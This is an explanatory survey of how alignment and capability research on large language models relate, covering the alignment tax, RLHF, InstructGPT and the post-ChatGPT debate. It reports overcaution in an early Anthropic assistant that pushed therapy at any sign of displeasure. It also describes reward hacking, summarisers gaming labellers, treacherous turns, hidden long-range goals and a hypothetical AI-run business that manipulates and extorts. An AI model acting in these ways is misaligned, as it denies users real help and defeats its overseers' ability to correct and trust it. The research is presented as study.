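# Alignment research and capability research on large language models: how they relate and whether the two communities are converging

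## What the two kinds of research are, and how they began apart (to 2018)

Alignment research aims to make an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, including in cases they cannot check. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do the same tasks better or more cheaply. In the mid-2010s, mostly different people did the two kinds of research, and they wrote for different readers. Since 2017, the two groups have exchanged methods, staff and money, especially in work on large language models. Researchers disagree about whether this exchange has made AI safer, brought dangerous AI closer, or both.

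A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict text and then adapt to answer questions, write code and act on a computer. The first and largest training run on text is called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has not been trained to help users. Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed its usual steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: staff collect typical requests and good sample answers, train the model to imitate the samples, gather people's comparisons between pairs of answers, train a second model on those comparisons, and then train the first model to get high scores from the second. Much of the later argument concerns post-training, because at that stage making a model behave well and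 making it useful can look like the same job.

An aligned system may cost more than an equally useful unaligned one, and the difference is called the alignment tax. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

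Leike splits the tax into lost performance, the labour and money that alignment work takes, and delay before release. He would convert lost performance into money by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to win back its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on one task in ten, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which seems to count the first answer as an extra.) He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch suppliers. But the tax can also be negative when the aligned model is more useful, which gives a company a commercial reason to do the alignment work.

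### The disputed border

The phrase "what users intend" does not clearly separate alignment research from capability research. The people who build a chess program intend it to win, so by that definition a program that wins more often is better aligned as well as more capable. Similarly, GPT-4 answered questions more as users wished than GPT-3 had, in large part because OpenAI put more computing power into it. If that improvement counts as progress in alignment, then adding computing power counts as alignment research.

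Alignment research can also improve a system's performance. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, as a way for people to supervise systems smarter than themselves. In their test on images, debate made the classifications more accurate.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has replied that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its designer intended it to be trying to do. Paul Christiano similarly told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. A chess program that loses because it cannot look far enough ahead is trying to win but lacks the ability, which more computing power would provide.

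Byrnes then points out that much capability work is clearly not alignment work. This includes faster and cheaper chips, the software libraries for running neural networks on them, optimisers such as Adam (procedures for adjusting a network's values during training), and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). He grants that if capability research covers anything that makes an AI more useful to somebody, then alignment research is part of it, but a very small part.

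This reply shows that most capability work is not alignment work, but not that alignment work has no effect on capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Byrnes has a further argument that comes closer to addressing it. Some people are highly competent and have no compassion, so competence does not require compassion. An AI company could build agents like that, which plan, invent and do science very well, and sell them at a profit for as long as it could keep them under control. The problem of giving such agents decent motives would remain unsolved, because the company would not need to solve it to sell them.

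Byrnes concludes from this that people who want to reduce the danger should leave alone the technical problems that others will almost certainly solve anyway. This rule distinguishes alignment research from capability research by what would happen without the alignment researcher. It is more useful than a distinction based on definitions, but it depends on a forecast, so people who disagree about what companies will do unprompted will draw the line in different places.

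Part of the confusion comes from the word "alignment" itself. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find at least three ideals behind the word and ask, for each, what people are trying to align and with what.

Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want, as far as they can measure its behaviour. Training a language model to invent fewer facts is an example. Under this definition, any output less competent than the best possible one is slightly misaligned.

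Social judiciousness means that a system, as people actually use it, does not create or worsen bad trends in society. A recommendation system may reliably maximise clicks, as its owner wishes, and still not be socially judicious because it leaves its users addicted or polarised.

Takeover avoidance aims to prevent future systems more capable than people from steering the world towards outcomes people do not want. The standard fear is that a system will hide a long-range goal until humans can no longer interfere with it. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this context around 2016, and other researchers later borrowed it.

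Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete. Reducing a model's hallucinations serves task reliability, and also social judiciousness because it reduces misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes the system more competent. Similarly, training a model so that nothing in its written reasoning looks objectionable improves its behavior on every visible measure, but may also teach it to hide what it intends. They grant that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, serve all of these ideals.

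They argue from examples, which show that the ideals can conflict but not how often. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often reducing invented facts also improves the abilities a scheming system would need.

If alignment means task reliability, alignment research and capability research were never apart, so asking whether they are converging only makes sense under a narrower definition. From here on, "alignment" is used in Christiano's sense, to mean what the system is trying to do, and it includes cases that people cannot check. Takeover is the worst failure of alignment in this sense, but a present-day chatbot that tries to please its user rather than tell the truth is a failure of the same kind.

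### What convergence would mean

"Are they converging?" is really several questions, and there is no reason to expect one answer to all of them.

The two communities could converge in their methods, their people and venues, their incentives, or their aims. Convergence in methods would mean that both use the same techniques, perhaps to the point where an alignment paper and a capability paper differ mainly in their introductions. Convergence in people and venues would mean that the same individuals do both kinds of work, and that they publish, read and find jobs in the same places. Incentives concern why a company pays for alignment work. It may do so because the work improves the product, or only because regulators or its own staff insist, and the difference becomes visible when the alignment tax goes up. Aims include what outcome the researchers want, what they would give up for it, and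 when they would agree to stop.

Methods are probably the easiest thing to share and aims the hardest. Weapons inspectors and weapons designers know much the same physics.

### Separate beginnings

In 2002, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed differential technological development, the oldest of the ideas that alignment researchers brought to capability research. He argued that societies should hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up the ones that protect against such threats. The proposal concerns the order in which technologies arrive and doesn't require giving any of them up permanently.

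In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the policy would mean delaying advanced AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding research on AI safety and biosafety. How long to delay depends on two kinds of risk. A step risk is one that humanity runs once, in crossing a threshold such as the first superintelligent machine. A state risk is one that it runs every year it remains in a given state. Another year of delay is worthwhile if a year of alignment research reduces the step risk by more than the year adds in risk from other sources, such as somebody building self-replicating nanotechnology in the meantime. Alignment research presumably has diminishing returns, so at some point further delay would no longer be worthwhile. By this reasoning, a delay of a year looks worthwhile but a delay of many centuries does not.

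Under the policy, capability researchers should go slower. It is unclear who would make them, and the essay concedes that the coordination would be hard.

The policy also assumes that people can tell dangerous work from protective work. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in 1955, writing about technology in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his prediction that any separation of useful from harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". He thought the parts of technology and its underlying sciences were too intertwined for anyone to hold back one and keep the rest. In 2022, researchers began trying to measure whether this is true of AI safety.

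The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on alignment separately from capability research, using mathematics. Its first research agenda, in 2014, led to years of work on how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Such a reasoner is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against one another. The agenda's introduction, reproduced in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, argues that theoretical research could start right away and would make smarter-than-human systems easier to align later.

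One result was logical induction, a method for a reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. MIRI accepted that practising engineers had no use for it. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that the aim was "deconfusion", by which he meant reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

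MIRI thought capability researchers might well succeed without understanding what they had made. Soares gives evolution as a precedent. It selected for the spread of genes, with no model of what it was doing, and produced creatures that invented birth control. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that each improve the score a little, and they too could end up with a powerful system whose goals differ from the ones they trained for. MIRI therefore had little hope for work on making existing systems more robust. It judged that even great progress there would leave a more powerful system of the same type too opaque to align. Its researchers were instead looking for an alternative to gradient descent whose workings people could understand from the start, and they hoped to pass the finished understanding on to whoever was about to build a powerful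 system.

In the same November 2018 announcement, MIRI said it would now keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Part of the reason was that MIRI was in a hurry, writing for outsiders takes time, and half-formed ideas help few people. The most relevant reason here concerned capabilities, and Soares explained it with two comparisons.

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It keeps errors in check but doesn't make computers faster. Soares thought that if a successful theory of alignment turned out like that, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing an alignment theory of that kind might speed up AI in general, including AI that nobody could align. Soares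 did not think anyone could tell beforehand which sort of insight they had. He wrote that alignment and capabilities were so closely related that many ideas near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". He acknowledged that the worry shrinks if very powerful AI is near, because a new theory would then have no time to change how people build it.

MIRI's researchers gave some evidence for one part of this argument. They reported that they had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. There was hardly any evidence for the danger itself. MIRI pointed to no result of its own that had helped anybody build a stronger system, and it said outright that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction. The case rests on what an insight might lead to five or ten years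 later, which is about as hard to support as to refute.

The drawbacks were more definite. MIRI listed harder recruitment, harder fundraising, less outside criticism and lost chances to speed up other people's work, and it expected to suffer several of these in full. Soares also believed researchers would have to clear up the remaining confusions one after another, and he later used this idea to argue against speeding up AI.

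A group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had already taken a very different approach from within machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed the researchers whom MIRI expected to run into trouble. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The group held that one could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which they thought tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

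"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, using an office-cleaning robot as the running example. Two arise when the designer specifies the wrong goal. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or, if its reward depends on finding no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). A third arises when a good check exists but takes too much effort to apply often. The robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but it can't keep asking everyone in the building what they have lost (scalable oversight). The last two can arise even when the goal is right. The robot may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while it is learning (safe exploration), or later cause harm by applying habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

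They deliberately posed problems that a graduate student could start on straight away, such as how to keep a robot from causing side effects. A designer could penalise the robot by d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the present state of the world, s_i, and the state at the start, s_0. But a robot under that penalty resists every change, including those that other people make. The designer might instead compare the world with how it would have gone had the robot stood still. That removes the first fault, but it wrongly treats doing nothing as harmless, even when the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

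*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several such problems into small test environments and ran two standard learning algorithms in them. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed where that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither had any mechanism for detecting the difference.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from that of MIRI, which they placed in a "futurist community". They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. But the people were less separate than this suggests. Their paper's acknowledgements thank Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google, as well as Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, and the philosopher Toby Ord.

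They hoped capability researchers would collaborate by taking up the problems as ordinary research. One proposed experiment was to build a speech recogniser that accurately reports its uncertainty, for instance on noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents, without losing accuracy elsewhere. They add that success would have obvious practical value. Even a company that had never considered AI risk would want such a system. Choosing problems that capability researchers already had reasons to care about made solving them more likely, but it also made it harder to say afterwards which kind of research had produced the solution.

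Counts of papers partly support this. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise in safety research from 2015 on. Interpretability, the study of how to explain what a model is doing, grew the most. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can switch a system off), which they regard as long-term problems, drew little attention. But their search was very broad. The journal with the most technical papers in the collection was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the common topics, so much of the growth they found has nothing to do with alignment in the sense used here. The smaller literature on alignment was hard for them to count, because much of it was in preprints, blog posts and the comments under them, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its share.

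Christiano belonged to both camps. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and later in 2016 he argued that alignment researchers should focus mainly on what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any mental task that people can. It would be prosaic if engineers built it with the kinds of technique they already had, given enough data and computing power, and learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%. He thought that if it happened, nobody would know how to align the system, and that building it would not teach them how.

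His example was a business run by a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward, in this case profit. Such a business might sell cheaper goods than its human rivals. It might also manipulate and extort, and as it grew stronger, its owners and the police would lose control of it. People could agree to use only weakened systems that they can control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few cheats might soon overtake the honest majority.

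Christiano rejected the objection that work on unbuilt machines is premature. He argued that not knowing their design makes the work less productive, but not by enough to justify waiting. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends completely on a design detail that nobody knows yet, and the most likely possibility has a probability of one in four. A researcher who assumes that possibility will be right one time in four, so knowing the detail in advance would make the work at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility.

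Some MIRI researchers thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to get right, because they cover every solution anyone might ever think of. If the claim was true, he wanted strong evidence for it soon, since little else would persuade AI researchers to change course. The disagreement was friendly, and MIRI called him a top-tier researcher who was working directly on the core of the problem from outside the organization. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated a 10% risk that people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to, and he agreed that many people who care about AI risk would give a higher number.

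Christiano asked less of capability researchers than anyone else in this early history did. He expected them to continue with their existing methods and possibly succeed. He saw two ways to deal with the alignment tax, persuading developers to accept it or reducing it, and he worked mainly on reducing it. An alignment method would have to fit the systems that companies were already building, and the aligned system would have to compete with unaligned ones. Researchers can't find out whether a method meets these requirements by proving theorems about ideal reasoners. Christiano joined OpenAI, where researchers tested alignment methods by using them to train capable models, and he later ran its team for aligning language models.

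## Human feedback makes language models useful (2017 to 2022)

At OpenAI, Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training in which a model learns from people's comparisons. Alignment researchers developed the method because they could not write down exactly what they wanted a machine to do. Within about five years, it was a normal step in building a commercial chatbot. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the figures do not show what alignment adds or takes away today.

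Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started with video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Some of them worked at OpenAI and others, including Leike, at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that awards points for what the system does. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a rule that uses a robot's sensor readings to judge how well it scrambles an egg, and a rough approximation often leads to the reward hacking that the *Concrete Problems* group had described. A person can still tell a good backflip from a bad one without being able to do a backflip or write a reward function for it.

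The researchers therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. Meanwhile, the agent (the system in training) used the predicted rewards to practise and produced new clips for people to compare. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

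Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat a similar agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The network trained on those comparisons had learned only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

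The labour for about 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues hoped that learning from human preferences would eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed reward or, in the terms of the later debate, that the alignment tax would be zero. People could then use powerful systems to serve complicated human values instead of simple goals.

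### The method on text

OpenAI then applied the method to language, in which people express much of what they value. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable values in the network). At OpenAI, the people working on alignment already overlapped with those building the strongest language models. Three of the paper's eight authors, Jeffrey Wu, Alec Radford and Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-2 paper, and a fourth, Tom Brown, became first author of the paper on its much larger successor, GPT-3.

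A little feedback was enough to change a model's style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's cheerful or vividly descriptive passages to the original model's in 86 to 88% of cases. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 98% of the time with news articles. The labellers (the people paid to make the comparisons) still preferred its news summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, and its summaries of Reddit posts in 96%.

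The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they could check a copied sentence quickly. Copying kept 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, by the researchers' own count, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the model had learned to write summaries that hurried labellers would approve, rather than the good summaries the researchers wanted. Alignment researchers fear the same failure on tasks where nobody can spot it so easily.

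Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labellers much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labellers' choices against their own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The rest of the procedure became the standard form of RLHF.

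It follows the post-training steps that Leike listed. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, most of which the model wrote.

These comparisons train the reward model. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, r, for a request and an answer. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

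where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction to the two scores. A gap of 3 would imply a 95% chance. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Only the gap matters, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

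Finally, the language model trains against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

r − β log(π(answer) / π_start(answer)).

Here π(answer) is the probability that the current model writes this answer, π_start(answer) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the current model is 1,000 times more likely than the starting model to write some answer, and β is 0.02 (a value that OpenAI later used on GPT-3), the answer loses about 0.14 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the current model's answers is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from the starting model.

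The penalty keeps the answers varied, since otherwise the model might settle on a single kind of answer that scores well. It also keeps them similar to the answers in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores are unreliable on very different text.

To test how much this matters, Stiennon and colleagues trained models under progressively weaker penalties. With light training against the reward model, people liked the summaries better. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. When the models were optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, quality began to fall sooner and from a lower peak. The reward model was a better stand-in for human judgment than ROUGE, but a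 model trained against it for long enough still learned to exploit its errors.

Within those limits RLHF worked very well. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers their results by about five points. The team could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of human-written summaries, so nobody knows how well imitation would have done with the same amount of labour.

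They gave long-term concerns about misalignment as one motive for the work. They also called the technique generic and warned that someone could use it to make a model more persuasive or manipulative. RLHF uses the same algorithm to train a model towards whatever the labellers reward, whether that is honesty or persuasiveness.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's alignment team next applied RLHF to the full range of tasks customers gave GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but no post-training. When the team asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it instead wrote three more story assignments.

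In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000. The team used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. To save labour, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT.

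Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented content was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had learned more than its trainers' tastes.

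Other gains were smaller. InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. It wrote no less than GPT-3 without that instruction, and much more when prompted for toxic text. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

Other researchers, who wanted better general performance, were also training models to follow instructions, so they and the alignment team were by now aiming for much the same behaviour. They built FLAN and T0, large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, to make models better at tasks they had not been trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each collection for comparison. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. The alignment team had better data, because academic tasks mostly ask for things a program can mark, such as classifications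 and short answers, while 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Training with human feedback also took relatively little compute. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion calculations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was at that time a better investment than training larger ones, an argument a company could accept even if it didn't care about alignment.

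It is less clear how far InstructGPT advanced alignment in the sense used here. The labellers could judge most of the answers they saw, and the team acknowledged that it was not directly addressing problems that arise only with superhuman systems. It defended the work as a way to learn quickly what works in practice, and noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a component. During training, labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the finished models usually followed harmful instructions. The team also pointed out that the models had learned the preferences of only some contractors, researchers and customers.

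The labelling instructions also had side effects. When the team asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this. The team suspected that InstructGPT gave such answers because labellers were told to reward modesty about what one knows.

RLHF soon became a standard step in developing chatbots. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Anthropic and Google then used it for the competing chatbots Claude and Bard. It was awkward to run because PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once, and many developers of open models preferred simpler versions. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. The best possible model under the drift penalty has a known formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward as β log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))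 plus a constant. The constant cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so developers can put this expression into the reward-model loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Taxes and bonuses

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that performance fell on SQuAD and DROP (two reading comprehension tests), HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and wanted to remove it.

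Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. It adds a third term to the quantity that training maximises:

r − β log(π(answer) / π_start(answer)) + γ log π(pretraining text).

The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for predicting passages from GPT-3's original training data. The team set γ to 27.8. OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the models trained with this term. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better on every test.

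| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

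When the prompt contained worked examples, the pretraining term recovered all the points lost on SQuAD, about three quarters of those lost on DROP and translation, and more than were lost on HellaSwag. Without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. The imitation stage probably caused much of that loss, because a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only to imitate the contractors' answers scored 15.8 on DROP without examples. Adding worked examples raised InstructGPT's DROP score by 18 points and GPT-3's by only 8. This suggests that InstructGPT could still do much of the task, and that part of the apparent loss came from answers that weren't in the form the test required.

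Strengthening the drift penalty could not replace the pretraining term. When the team raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores still did not fully recover and the reward fell significantly.

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reported more encouraging results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. They first tried to get this behaviour without RLHF, by placing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each request. On programming tests, this prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size.

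RLHF produced a similar pattern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models scored much worse on standard language tests after RLHF. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when given no worked examples and did about the same when given some, which the paper calls an alignment bonus. RLHF on ordinary conversations even improved the programming of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. They added that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

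These findings do not fully agree with OpenAI's, since GPT-3 was larger than any of Anthropic's models and still did worse on some tests after plain RLHF. The choice of tests explains some of the difference, because Anthropic's were mostly multiple choice and did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where OpenAI had its largest losses. But both companies used HellaSwag, where plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's model and raised the scores of Anthropic's large ones. The training data and procedures also differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

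Anthropic did find a different drawback. Some early versions of its assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. A model can score well on harmlessness by learning to recognise and decline risky requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful, so the models had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The team partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of prompts that called for help. A standard exam would hardly detect this problem, but users would certainly notice it.

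*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how the tax grew during training. Its main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and a simpler method than PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model was trained on the selected answers. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the researchers compared the result with the same model after instruction training but before RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

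This model's size is within the range where Anthropic had found alignment taxes, so the two results are compatible. Lin and colleagues add that the tax also depends on the amount of training. Stopping training early reduces the tax, but the model also learns less of the behaviour that RLHF was meant to produce.

They then compared ways of improving this trade-off. The best was simply to average the network's parameters from before and after RLHF. This beat nearly every alternative, including OpenAI's method of adding pretraining data, which did better only on reading comprehension. The sample they replayed covered about 0.03% of the original data, and they suspected that it left out many abilities. Averaging reduced the alignment tax without eliminating it, and the question of how much ability models lose through alignment came up again with the reasoning models of later years.

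### New ability or old?

RLHF can improve a model by teaching it something new or by getting it to use what it already learned in pretraining. The InstructGPT results mostly support the second explanation. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3 because it answered their questions, even though it did worse on all four tests in the table. With worked examples, it scored 56% on HellaSwag, against 79% for GPT-3, and 24 on DROP, against 35.

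OpenAI made a more direct comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), testing GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so almost everything GPT-4 needed for these questions came from pretraining. However, multiple-choice questions only test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, while an assistant also has to write working programs and clear letters.

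The mathematics of the drift penalty seems at first to settle the matter. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best possible model under the penalty, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to

π_start(answer) × e^(r/β).

RLHF thus reweights the answers that the starting model might have given, and an answer that had no chance at the start still has none at the end. But with β at 0.02, scoring one point more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. In principle, RLHF could take an answer that the starting model would never have produced in practice and make it the usual one, and a model changed in this way should count as having gained an ability.

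Real training stops well short of that optimum. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took four times the divergence. This is expected if RLHF makes only small changes to the starting model, because the reward then grows with the size of the change and the divergence with its square. They conjectured that while this pattern holds, RLHF may be selecting among existing behaviours, and that a departure from it might reveal new ones, but they called the underlying question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

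The evidence suggests that RLHF in 2022 drew out abilities the models already had rather than adding new ones. This distinction mattered more to researchers than to customers, who could now get a useful answer by typing an ordinary request instead of writing a careful prompt. That made language models much easier to sell, and alignment researchers soon disagreed about whether it had also sped up a race to build more powerful ones.

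## Did alignment research speed up the race? The dispute after ChatGPT (2022 and 2023)

By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Microsoft and Google were soon racing to build chatbots into their products. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so some alignment researchers concluded that their field had helped start the race.

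That same month Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, published a defence of his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020.

### Christiano's defence

He began with a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it. Alignment researchers call the second problem a treacherous turn.

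Christiano already had possible remedies, but few people were interested in them before 2017. Most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no reason to care how it might fail later. He built the basic version of RLHF partly to change their minds. More ambitious proposals that build on RLHF, such as debate, also had to wait until it worked.

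He added that predictions about how RLHF will fail remain untested until someone builds a system with it and checks them. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution makes AI more useful, very few of them would end up able to put an idea into practice.

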